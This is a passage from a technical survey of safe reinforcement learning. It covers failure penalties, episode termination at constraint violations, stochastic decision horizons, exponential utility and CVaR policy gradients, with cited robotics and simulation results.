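A badly chosen reward can also raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Any positive failure penalty was enough when they rewarded the satellite only for settling at its target height. Giving it 1 point for being near that height at any speed required a penalty of 111, because it could collect the reward even when it was moving too fast to avoid failure. Subtracting reward for high speeds and thruster use required a penalty of 136.

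These guarantees apply when the goal is never to fail. If a constraint allows some failures, a penalty may not single out the right policy. In a small example from the same paper, an agent can either stay where it is or take a reward and fail, and the constraint lets it choose failure with probability at most 0.1. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy has the same value. Schmid and colleagues' weighted coin solves this problem by mixing two policies in the required proportion.

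Random dynamics cause another problem. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action is unsafe if even the best later behaviour leads to a violation with probability of at least $p$. Their penalty formula works only if $q\gamma^H>p$, where $q$ is the minimum probability that an unsafe action leads to a violation within $H$ steps. They also note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so the condition never holds and the formula gives no valid penalty. More generally, however large the penalty $K$ is, two actions can be close enough in risk that the difference in reward determines which is preferred. For example, if one action has a 9.9 per cent risk and another 10.1 per cent, their expected penalties differ by only 0.2 per cent of $K$.

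Policies that act at random can't meet a strict guarantee either. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for choosing actions randomly, to keep it exploring. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues show in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) that no finite penalty then exactly reproduces the constrained problem, though a large enough one comes as close as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is the same as in the constrained problem. In a grid world with a cliff, a larger bonus also had the useful side effect of moving the most likely path further from the edge, where fewer actions are safe.

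A designer rarely knows the time to failure or the worst safe return, so the formulas are more useful for showing what raises the threshold than for calculating it. Choosing a huge penalty instead can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. The 2021 paper leaves open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy.

### Ending the episode at a violation

Early termination was first used to speed up training, for example by ending a simulation once the robot has fallen over. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned it into a general method for constrained problems in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. Let $b_t$ be the cost so far and $d$ the budget. Their early-terminated decision process leaves the reward unchanged while $b_t\le d$. Once the cost exceeds the budget, the agent moves to a state it can never leave and receives a fixed reward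 $r_e$. They assume the original constrained problem is deterministic and prove that, for a low enough $r_e$, the early-terminated process has the same optimal policy.

Termination saves the agent from exploring regions it should never enter. If 400 of a task's 1,000 states are unsafe and inescapable, one bound implies that, in the worst case, any algorithm that works on the original problem can lose at least 1.7 times as much reward while learning as a suitable algorithm for the terminated version.

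However, an agent whose episodes end early sees much less of the world. In a maze with lava, a randomly moving agent whose episodes end at the lava rarely gets far from the start. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the policy a learned summary of its recent experience to help it generalise to places it had rarely visited. They also set the budget to zero in their experiments, so any cost ended the episode. A zero budget worked on most standard benchmarks, but it fails on tasks that require incurring some cost.

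Designers also use termination to block unwanted shortcuts. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated humanoid whose episodes end if it puts both feet on the board, twists too far out of line with it or crouches too low. The paper has no experiments that remove these rules one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

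### Constraints as Terminations

Ending the episode at any violation becomes impractical when there are many constraints. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under more than 60 constraints on joint torques, speeds, collisions and walking style. If an untrained robot met each of 60 constraints at 95 per cent of steps, independently of the others, it would meet all of them at about 5 per cent of steps, so nearly every episode would end before the robot had learned anything.

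Their method, Constraints as Terminations (CaT), makes the probability of termination depend on the size of the violation. Up to a constant factor, the objective is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,r_t\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k)\Big],\qquad \delta=\max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\Big).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent violation of that limit. The clip function keeps the ratio between 0 and 1, and $p_i^{\max}$ caps the termination probability. If a joint exceeds its torque limit by 2 units, with $c_i^{\max}=8$ and $p_i^{\max}=0.25$, then $\delta=0.25\times0.25\approx0.06$. All rewards from that step on keep 94 per cent of their weight. The simulation doesn't restart, so the robot can still learn to recover.

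Chane-Sane and colleagues set the cap to 1 for collisions and foot forces, which they call hard constraints. For the other, soft constraints, they raised the cap from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Violating a hard constraint is certain to end the reward only if the violation is at least as large as the recent maximum. As the robot improves and that maximum falls, the same violation brings a higher termination probability. This keeps the training signal strong, but it also changes the objective during training, so the objective doesn't correspond to a fixed survival probability.

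*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies CaT to the capture of tumbling objects, points out that the maximum in the formula keeps simultaneous violations from adding up to an overwhelming penalty. Engineers can therefore add constraints without retuning the others. However, *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that the penalty for breaking several limits at once is no larger than the penalty for the worst violation alone. A robot that has already badly exceeded its torque limit has no incentive at that step to respect a speed limit that it would exceed only slightly.

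The method needs only a few extra lines of code. The program multiplies each reward by $1-\delta$ and replaces the usual yes-or-no signal for the end of an episode with $\delta$. (One sentence of the 2024 paper says to multiply by $\delta$, but its equation and its algorithm both use $1-\delta$.)

The method also assumes that rewards are not negative, because with negative rewards a violation would reduce the robot's future losses. Adding a constant makes the rewards nonnegative, but the constant also sets how much the robot gains from continuing, so its size affects how cautious the robot becomes.

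On flat ground in simulation, with four seeds, CaT earned an average total reward of 682.9 and exceeded a torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8 per cent for a method that adds penalties to the training loss. Ending the reward at any violation earned 0, as did using only the hard constraints, so the partial terminations for soft constraints were essential in this task. The trained policy also worked on the real robot, which climbed stairs and a high platform. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) later adapted the method to algorithms that reuse old data, and trained the same robot to clear obstacles 1.5 times its height using a depth camera.

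### Stochastic decision horizons

CaT leaves open which constrained problem, if any, its terminations solve. Milosevic and colleagues answer that question for their own method, stochastic decision horizons. Each state and action has a continuation probability $\alpha$, which in their experiments is

$$\alpha_t=\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_i c_{i,t}\Big),$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is now the size of violation $i$ at step $t$ and $\beta$ sets the strictness. Unlike CaT, this formula adds simultaneous violations together. With $\beta=0.2$, a total violation of 1 gives $\alpha\approx0.82$, and ten such steps in a row leave later rewards with about 14 per cent of their weight.

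The algorithm multiplies both the reward and the discount by this probability, so $r_t$ becomes $\alpha_t r_t$ and $\gamma$ becomes $\gamma\alpha_t$. This reduces the reward at the violating step and the weight of all later rewards.

To see what this optimises, let the episode end at a random time $\mathcal T$, with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. Let $B_t$ be 1 if the agent has passed every continuation draw up to step $t$, and 0 otherwise. The constrained problem is to maximise the expected reward at time $\mathcal T$, counting it only if $B_{\mathcal T}=1$, while keeping $\mathbb P(B_{\mathcal T}=1)\ge\rho$. With a multiplier $\eta$ on the constraint, the Lagrangian is

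$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\alpha_k\Big)(r_t+\eta)\Big]-\eta\rho.$$

The multiplier $\eta$ appears as a constant added to the reward because, as in the earlier argument about offsets, the agent collects $\eta$ only while it continues, so the total it collects from $\eta$ is proportional to its survival probability. An ordinary algorithm can therefore train on the shifted reward for a fixed $\eta$, but the designer still has to adjust $\eta$ to reach a particular $\rho$.

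The survival probability here is an average over random episode lengths, so it doesn't guarantee survival to a fixed time. The continuation draw is also part of the model, so when it ends an episode, that doesn't necessarily mean the robot has physically failed. If $\alpha$ never falls below 0.8, even a catastrophic step leaves most of the future reward in place.

Some tasks already contain a suitable offset. If the reward is 1 minus the effort used, the constant 1 rewards survival even when $\eta=0$. Removing the constant would give an equivalent objective in episodes of fixed length, but when failure ends the episode, it would give the agent a reason to fail.

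### What stops when continuation fails

Many algorithms keep the policy close to a reference policy by penalizing each action according to how much more likely it is under the policy than under the reference. Once continuation has failed and the reward has stopped, the designer has to decide whether this penalty should stop too.

Under what Milosevic and colleagues call absorbing-state semantics, the charge stops because the decision process is over. Under virtual termination, only the reward stops; the agent keeps making decisions, and the charge continues at its ordinary discounted weight. The simulator keeps running in both cases. Milosevic and colleagues combine absorbing states with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm with an entropy bonus, to get AS-SAC, and virtual termination with maximum a posteriori policy optimisation to get VT-MPO.

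With absorbing states, the penalty for deviating from a reference policy acts as another reward whose total depends on how long the agent survives. In soft actor-critic, the reference policy is normally uniform and contributes a constant at each step, which programmers leave out because it usually doesn't change the optimal policy. But when the policy affects how many steps count, the constant acts like any other reward offset, and Milosevic and colleagues give an example in which omitting it changes the optimal policy.

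### Teaching simulated muscles to walk

The main test used three simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus muscular effort. The continuation probability fell when a body walked too slowly, hit the ground with a force above 1.3 times body weight, strained its joints or used too many muscles. $\eta$ stayed at 0, and $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.2 over the first five million steps.

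VT-MPO was compared with Effort Weight Adaptation, an established method that adjusts the penalty on effort during training. The final measure, which neither method used in training, was a score out of 100 for how closely the joint angles and ground forces matched those of healthy people.

| Muscles | VT-MPO | Effort Weight Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 | 62.9% | 64.6% |

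On the largest model, VT-MPO's average score over three seeds peaked after 21 million steps, while the older method's peaked after 90 million. These figures don't measure how long each method took to reach the same score. VT-MPO had a clearer advantage in stability, walking steadily within about 5 to 10 million steps on all three bodies, while the older method fluctuated as its weights changed.

AS-SAC's successful runs scored nearly 90 per cent on the smallest body, but its results depended more on the random seed. In a simpler test that limited only speed, one of its three runs on the largest body failed.

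None of this isolates the effect of the survival objective, because the two methods also differ in their rewards and in how they handle the limits. In a separate test on the 22-muscle body, training the policy on survival alone didn't increase survival, and it reduced the task return. This is some evidence that the offset of 1 was large enough.

### Violation-depth profiles

The eight Safety Gymnasium tasks in their second test set a limit on total cost, which the survival objective doesn't measure directly. Milosevic and colleagues therefore ask when a survival probability also determines the expected cost. Let $G_t$ be the cost accumulated up to step $t$. The violation-depth profile is

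$$\Omega(b)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1[G_t\ge b]\Big],$$

the discounted time that the agent spends with an accumulated cost of at least $b$. The expected discounted cost is $1-\gamma$ times the area under this curve. The survival probability is

$$1-\beta(1-\gamma)\int_0^\infty e^{-\beta b}\,\Omega(b)\,db,$$

which gives most weight to small values of $b$. Once a run has built up a large cost, further violations hardly change its survival probability, although they still add to the total cost.

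If the profile is an exponential curve that starts at its maximum possible height, $\Omega(b)=e^{-b/m}/(1-\gamma)$, the expected cost is $m$ and the survival probability is $1/(1+\beta m)$. Keeping the expected cost below $d$ is then the same as keeping the survival probability above $1/(1+\beta d)$. With $\beta=0.2$ and $d=25$, the survival probability must be above $1/6$.

The starting height matters as much as the shape. With $\beta=0.2$, a profile that starts at full height with $m=5$ has an expected cost of 5 and a survival probability of 0.5. A profile that starts at 60 per cent of full height with $m=25$ has the same survival probability but an expected cost of 15. An algorithm that uses only survival probability can't distinguish these policies.

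CarButton, in which a simulated car must press buttons while avoiding obstacles, has this problem. Its profile is nearly exponential but has the wrong height. When Milosevic and colleagues trained AS-SAC on CarButton with different fixed values of $\beta$, it either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. The match was closest on two running tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah.

On PointGoal, the profile gave no clear prediction. Neither of the paper's methods met the cost limit of 25 after one million steps, but after three million steps, AS-SAC had an average cost of 23.3 and a reward of 18.1. The standard deviation of the cost was 11.4, so some of those runs probably still exceeded the limit.

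A designer can measure a profile of how violations accumulate before any safety training, as was done with agents trained on reward alone. The result is only a guide, because safety training changes the profile and the relation has to hold for the final policy. If the limit really is a budget, it is safer to show the agent how much remains, as Sauté RL does.

### The log-survival reward

If the probability of surviving each step is known, its logarithm can also be used as the reward. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, models an agent that survives step $t$ with probability $p_t$, which depends on its state, and sets $r_t=\log p_t$. The sum of these rewards is the log of the probability of surviving the sequence of states the agent visits.

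The agent's overall survival probability is an average over many sequences, however, and the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs:

$$\log\mathbb E\Big[\prod_t p_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\log p_t\Big].$$

Yoshida's reward trains the policy to maximise the right-hand side, which is only a lower bound on the log survival probability. The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of sequences the policy produces and that distribution conditional on survival. It is zero if every sequence has the same survival probability.

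The bound can rank a less safe policy higher. Suppose one policy survives with probability 0.9 on half of its runs and 0.1 on the other half. Its overall survival probability is 0.5, and its average log survival probability is $-1.20$. Another policy survives with probability 0.4 on every run, so its average log survival probability is $-0.92$. The second policy scores higher under the log reward, although it survives less often.

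Yoshida tested the reward on an agent that had to keep its battery near 60 per cent, find food and avoid poison in a small grid. The survival probability at battery level $E$ was $\exp(-(E-60)^2/1000)$, so its logarithm was a quadratic penalty for deviating from 60. Eating poison halved the survival probability, which reduced the agent's reward by 0.69. The agent learned to keep its battery near the target, ate no poison in a typical run, and survived much longer than one that acted at random.

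The reward is the logarithm of the survival probability, so it can't handle a strict violation, where that probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. The reward is also never positive, so if a program stopped adding up rewards at death, the agent could avoid the remaining negative rewards by dying. Yoshida's derivation instead sums the log rewards along the whole sequence, whether or not the agent would have died.

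With stochastic decision horizons, $\alpha_t=\exp(-\beta c_t)$, so the log reward is $-\beta c_t$ and maximising its expected sum is the same as minimising the expected total cost. Suppose one run in ten accumulates a cost of 50 and the rest have none, with $\beta=0.2$ and no discount. The survival probability is about 0.9, but the lower bound implied by the expected cost of 5 is only $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

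## Exponential utility and conditional value at risk

Expected cost counts every violation equally, while survival probability counts only the first. Designers can also use risk-sensitive objectives such as exponential utility, which makes each further violation matter less than the one before, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst episodes.

### From expected violations to survival

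The exponential utility of the violation count $N$ is

$$U_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta N}\big],$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the strictness. A clean episode scores 1, and each violation multiplies the score by $e^{-\beta}$. (Stochastic decision horizons weight later rewards by the same kind of product.)

| Violations $N$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
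| 1 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.607 | 0.0067 | 0.000000000014 |

At $\beta=0.1$ the score falls almost in a straight line, by a little under a tenth per violation. At $\beta=5$ one violation is nearly as bad as five. The algebra confirms both impressions. For small $\beta$, $e^{-\beta N}\approx1-\beta N$, so $U_\beta\approx1-\beta C$, and maximising it amounts to minimising expected violations. For any $\beta$, a failed episode scores at most $e^{-\beta}$, and therefore

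$$S\;\le\;U_\beta\;\le\;S+e^{-\beta}(1-S).$$

At $\beta=5$ the utility is within 0.7 percentage points of survival probability.

The score $e^{-\beta N}$ is a bounded function of the whole episode, so the general policy gradient formula applies. Splitting $N$ into the violations up to step $t$ and those after it gives

$$\nabla_\theta U_\beta=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;e^{-\beta\sum_{k\le t}c_k}\;e^{-\beta\sum_{k>t}c_k}\Big].$$

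Like the survival gradient, the exponential-utility gradient keeps a factor for past violations. In the survival gradient, this factor is 0 after any violation, while with exponential utility each violation multiplies it by $e^{-\beta}$, so later actions still count, but less.

The robot with two driveways illustrates the transition. In ordinary traffic its hazards are 0.4 and 0.2, and with $w=1-e^{-\beta}$ the utility is $(1-0.4w)(1-0.2w)$. The table gives the derivatives of this utility with respect to the probabilities of crossing at once, divided by $w$ so that the rows are on the same scale.

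| Objective | $q_1$ | $q_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Minus expected violations | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta=0.1$ | −0.49 | −0.48 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta=1$ | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta=5$ | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Survival probability | −0.40 | −0.30 |

An intermediate $\beta$ also changes what the robot does after a collision. Suppose the objective is $J+50\,U_\beta$, and crossing a driveway without waiting saves one point but causes a collision half the time. After $n$ collisions, the risk of another lowers the expected value of $50\,U_\beta$ by $50\times e^{-\beta n}\times0.5\times(1-e^{-\beta})$ points. With $\beta=1$, that is 15.8 points before any collision, 5.8 after one, 2.1 after two and 0.8 after three, so the robot stays careful until its third collision. With $\beta=5$, the loss is only 0.17 points after one collision, so the robot becomes careless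 after its first collision, as it would under a survival objective.

The past factor is easy to drop by mistake. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, derive the full gradient for an exponential of the return, then remove the factor on the ground that past rewards are independent of later actions. That argument works for a sum but not for a product, where removing the past factor changes the direction of the gradient. With a busy first driveway and a large $\beta$, the correct derivatives are $-0.40$ and $-0.05$, but the shortened formula gives $-0.40$ and $-0.50$. It directs most of the improvement to the second driveway, although most episodes have already failed by then. The shortened update still trains every action for the utility of the rest of the episode, which keeps the robot careful after a collision, but it no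 longer follows the gradient of $U_\beta$.

### Which way the risk preference points

Papers on exponential utility usually take a logarithm and allow either sign of $\beta$, as Granados and Pacheco do in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026):

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\big]=\mathbb E[G]+\frac\beta2\operatorname{Var}(G)+\cdots$$

A negative $\beta$ is called risk-averse, because it penalises variance, and a positive one risk-seeking. If the return is $-N$, positive values of $\beta$ lead to survival probability. Survival is therefore a risk-seeking objective in this technical sense, because among policies with the same expected number of violations, survival probability is higher for those that concentrate them in a few terrible episodes.

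The risk-averse alternative minimises $\mathbb E[e^{\beta N}]$ with $\beta>0$, which grows with every violation. The two policies compared earlier both average 0.05 violations, one with a single violation in 5 per cent of episodes and the other with 100 violations in 0.05 per cent. With $\beta=0.1$, the first scores 1.005 and the second about 12, so this objective favours the first policy, while survival probability favours the second. A designer who mainly fears a delivery in which the robot hits many people needs the risk-averse objective, which penalises repeated violations more heavily than expected cost does. Survival probability does not penalise them at all after the first.

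The risk-averse sign should also make policies more robust to errors in the simulator, because training with it is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can make bad episodes more likely but is penalized for each departure from the original probabilities. Noorani and colleagues show this equivalence using a known duality. They trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 and tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, with ten runs per method. Average scores hardly differed at the training length, but the risk-averse agents coped best as the length changed.

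### Keeping the exponentials under control

Exponentials of long sums quickly become too large or too small for standard floating-point numbers. An agent that balances a pole for 200 steps at one point per step has a return of 200, and $e^{200}$ is about $7\times10^{86}$, far above the 32-bit maximum of about $3\times10^{38}$. In the same format, $e^{-200}$ rounds to zero. On the survival side, $e^{-\beta N}$ never exceeds 1, so it can't overflow, but it can still round to zero. If a critic outputs zero for every risky state, its outputs can't be used to compare the actions that lead to those states.

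In *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022) show that in the risk-averse case, when an algorithm estimates an exponential cost from one long run, the noise in each update can have infinite variance, even if the current estimate is exactly right. They cap the exponential, which introduces an error, but prove that the estimate still converges to the correct cost if the cap rises slowly enough during training.

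Granados and Pacheco address the critic. Working entirely with logarithms would avoid huge numbers, but the log of a sampled value is a biased estimate of the log of an average. Their critic therefore learns on the exponential scale, while its network outputs only the exponent. Let $x$ be the predicted exponent and $y$ the target. The gradient of the squared error contains the factor

$$e^x(e^x-e^y)=e^{x+\max(x,y)}f(x,y),$$

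where $f$ always lies between $-1$ and 1. All the danger is in the exponential in front. The algorithm subtracts a common constant from that exponent across each batch of data, which only rescales the update, and then clips the result to between $-5$ and 5. No sample can then have more than about 150 times the weight of another, though the clipping also distorts the true proportions.

They tested four values of $\beta$ on pole balancing, from $-1$ to 1. A critic that directly represented the exponential learned the task for only one value, while the stabilised critic learned it for all four. They then built a full algorithm, risk-sensitive exponential actor-critic (rsEAC), and tested it on a pendulum task with random noise in the reward on one side of the track. The agent avoided the noisy side with $\beta=-1$ and preferred it with $\beta=1$, earning high returns over five seeds in both cases.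 R-AC, an earlier actor-critic method from Noorani and colleagues, earned low returns and showed no clear preference for either side.

The harder tests used three simulated bodies (Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant) that could run in either direction, with noisy rewards in one direction. Over ten seeds, rsEAC learned to avoid the noise and outperformed R-AC on all three bodies. It performed about as well as a leading method based on reward variance, and better on Ant, the most complex body. The comparison with R-AC was not quite even, because the values of $\beta$ tried for rsEAC included a milder one, $-0.0025$, than any tried for R-AC.

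Such small values suggest that the method is still delicate. In a simple grid world with a cliff, $\beta=-10$ made the value estimates explode, and the agent never reached its destination. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their remedies may not suffice in every setting and that $\beta$ needs tuning for each task. All their tests put the risk in the reward, so they don't measure how well the method would train on counts of violations.

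### The gradient of CVaR

Conditional value at risk takes a more direct approach to bad episodes. It is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. Let $x_\alpha$ be the $\alpha$-quantile, the return that separates this worst fraction from the rest. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, give a form that makes the gradient easy to derive:

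$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_x\Big\{x-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(x-G)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x-G)^+$ is the shortfall of the return below $x$, or zero if there is none. The maximum is at $x=x_\alpha$.

A change in $\theta$ moves the quantile as well as the returns. At a maximum, however, a small movement of $x$ has no first-order effect, so we can hold $x$ fixed at $x_\alpha$ while differentiating. What remains is the expectation of a function of the whole episode, and the general policy gradient formula gives

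$$\nabla_\theta\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1[G\le x_\alpha]\,(G-x_\alpha)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes contributes. Suppose a batch has ten episodes, $\alpha=0.3$, and the three worst returns are $-40$, $-10$ and 5. The estimated quantile is 5, so the three episodes have weights of $-15$, $-5$ and 0, and the other seven have no effect. Because weights are never positive, training makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, and the policy learns nothing directly from the good ones.

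### Yes-or-no failures

Now let the loss be 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise, with failure probability $p=1-S$. If $p$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction contains all the failures and some clean episodes, and the average loss is $p/\alpha$. If $p$ is above $\alpha$, every episode in the worst fraction is a failure. Hence

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\Big(1,\frac p\alpha\Big).$$

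When the failure probability is below $\alpha$, this is the failure probability divided by $\alpha$, and its gradient points in the same direction as the survival gradient. Above $\alpha$, it equals 1 and its gradient is zero, so the policies that most need to improve get no signal. With $\alpha=0.05$, a policy that fails in 3 per cent of episodes has a gradient 20 times as long as the ordinary survival gradient, while one that fails in 30 per cent has none. At the two driveways in ordinary traffic, the failure probability is 0.52, so any $\alpha$ below that gives no signal.

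Counting violations instead of recording a single failure restores some signal, though of a different kind. Both driveways end in a collision in 8 per cent of episodes. With $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth consists of those episodes and others with one collision, so the average count is $1+0.08/0.2=1.4$. A small change in the policy affects this average only through the probability of two collisions. After multiplying by $\alpha$, the derivatives of minus this CVaR are $-0.10$ for $q_1$ and $-0.20$ for $q_2$. Adding the survival derivatives, $-0.40$ and $-0.30$, gives $-0.50$ in both cases, which is the derivative of minus expected violations. This is because survival depends on whether a first collision occurs, this CVaR depends on whether a second does, and expected violations counts both.

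At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the expected cost. For a graded cost, lowering $\alpha$ moves CVaR toward the cost of the worst possible episode, which is the opposite of what a large $\beta$ does in $U_\beta$. So $\alpha$ doesn't move the objective smoothly from average cost to survival.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the same problem arises whenever the worst returns are all equal and make up more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. Each episode is either above the quantile, where it has no weight, or exactly at it, where $G-x_\alpha=0$. Random variation between batches rarely fixes this. For example, if the worst quarter of returns are identical, $\alpha=0.05$ and each batch has 400 episodes, the probability of escaping the problem within a million updates is below one in ten million.

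They also described a broader problem they called blindness to success. Even when the gradient isn't zero, an agent that discovers a good strategy may never learn from it, because the good episodes don't fall in the worst fraction.

In their Guarded Maze, for example, the agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching a target. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20 per cent of episodes, a guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32. The short route has the better average return, but the long route has the better CVaR at $\alpha=0.05$. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long route in as many as half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes was passed to the optimiser. In most updates, the worst 5 per cent were all episodes in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target, for a return of exactly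 $-32$.

Greenberg and colleagues start training with $\alpha=1$, so that every episode counts, and lower it steadily to the target over the first 80 per cent of training. With this schedule alone, the agent learned the short route, because early training doesn't account for risk. They added a sampler that generates difficult conditions more often, such as episodes with a guard, and corrects for the changed frequencies. The sampler alone also failed, but with both, the agent learned the long route. In a driving game with $\alpha=0.01$, the combination reduced the average loss in the worst episodes by 28 per cent compared with the baselines. The sampler requires control over the training conditions, which is possible in a simulator but mostly not on a real pavement.

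Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by building the policy as a mixture of an ordinary reward-seeking policy and an adjustable one. The reward-seeking part raises the worst returns, so they are no longer all equal. The mixture suits tasks in which caution matters only in a few places, such as the start of the maze, where the agent picks its route.

### Return capping

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but limit how much a good one can count. They maximise

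$$\mathbb E\big[\min(G,x)\big]$$

for a cap $x$, and prove that if the cap equals the $\alpha$-quantile of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the capped return also maximises CVaR. The form of CVaR with the shortfall makes this plausible, because $(x-G)^+=x-\min(G,x)$, so once $x$ is fixed, only the capped return is left to maximise.

For yes-or-no failures, the cap removes the flat region. Suppose a clean episode returns 1 and a failed one returns 0. If the best policy fails in less than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, the correct cap is 1. This cap leaves every return unchanged, so training maximises survival probability no matter how often the current policy fails.

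The correct cap is unknown in advance, so the algorithm moves its estimate toward the quantile of the current policy after each update. In the yes-or-no case, this would lower the cap to 0 while failures are common, and the gradient would vanish again. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum cap, usually a little above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing.

The method also assigns credit step by step, by replacing each reward with the change in the capped running total. With a cap of 5, rewards of 3, 4 and $-2$ give running totals of 3, 7 and 5. The cap turns these totals into 3, 5 and 5, so the agent receives 3, 2 and 0. Ordinary algorithms can then use reward-to-go.

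This construction shows why an optimal CVaR policy generally depends on past outcomes. Suppose the cap is 10. A robot that already has 12 points and can't lose more than 2 gains nothing from further care or effort. If it had 3 points in the same place, every point up to the cap would count. Mead and colleagues therefore add the sum of past rewards to the state. A robot far below the cap maximises its expected return, including any penalties still to come, so a bad start doesn't make it indifferent to further harm, whereas under a survival objective it does.

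In a harder version of the Guarded Maze, with no limit on the step penalties, all six return-capping runs found the long route. A version of the standard CVaR method built on PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, found it in two of six runs, took the short route in one, and never learned to reach the target in the other three. None of the runs with the unmodified CVaR gradient reached the target. In a simpler grid maze, return capping and the PPO version both succeeded consistently, but the PPO version needed about twice as many steps.

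The minimum cap mattered a lot in both mazes, and the theoretically correct value worked badly. With a high cap, the agent settled on the short route early and stopped exploring. A low cap made it indifferent to route length at first, which gave it time to find the long route. In Lunar Lander, with a random bonus for landing on the right, the do-nothing setting did not consistently produce the cautious policy. Mead and colleagues instead used the CVaR of an ordinary reward-maximising policy, which took an extra 400,000 steps to train.

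### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below $\alpha$. They maximise

$$(1-\omega)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)+\omega\,\mathbb E_{u\sim[0,\alpha]}\big[x_u\big],$$

where $x_u$ is the $u$-quantile of the return and $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. Both terms have the same value, so the weighting doesn't change the goal. What differs is the way the algorithm estimates their gradients. The CVaR term uses the worst episodes alone, as before. For the quantile term, a critic predicts many quantiles of the future return from each state, and every episode can train it.

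At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a quantile level between 0 and $\alpha$. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the predicted quantile and finds the level in the new state whose predicted quantile matches the remainder. An unlucky step raises the level because the agent then needs a better result from the remaining steps to reach the same total. In the simplest version, an action gets weight $u$ if the result exceeds the predicted $u$-quantile and $u-1$ if it falls short. At $u=0.1$, the weights are $0.1$ and $-0.9$, so a success counts in the action's favour.

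Luo and Delage compared the methods over ten seeds, with only 20 episodes per update. In a grid maze with $\alpha=0.1$, the standard CVaR gradient used just two episodes per batch and failed. Return capping earned high returns but didn't find the cautious route in every run, while the combined method found it quickly and reliably. In Lunar Lander, the combined method had the best CVaR and was the only one that landed on the safe side nearly 100 per cent of the time. On the noisy pendulum task, return capping and the combined method both earned high returns, but of the two, only the combined method consistently avoided the noise.

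The maze result may understate how well return capping performs. Luo and Delage set the cap at the true quantile of the optimal policy, and Mead and colleagues had found that a cap that high tends to produce the short route. Luo and Delage also ran all the on-policy methods without PPO's usual clipping, so their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Nobody has proved that the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary start. Letting $\omega$ decay to zero avoids the question, because training then ends as ordinary CVaR optimisation. The policy depends only on the current state, not on past rewards, which makes it easier to learn but can exclude the true optimum.

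Another way to use more of the data is to fit a curve to the worst losses. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on a 2025 method that applies extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events, to all losses above a threshold, so that learning doesn't depend only on the few losses beyond the quantile. The 2025 method estimated the gradient by changing one parameter at a time, which is impractical for a large network. The 2026 paper reformulates the method for neural networks. Fitting a curve can help only if losses vary in size, so it can't help with yes-or-no failures.

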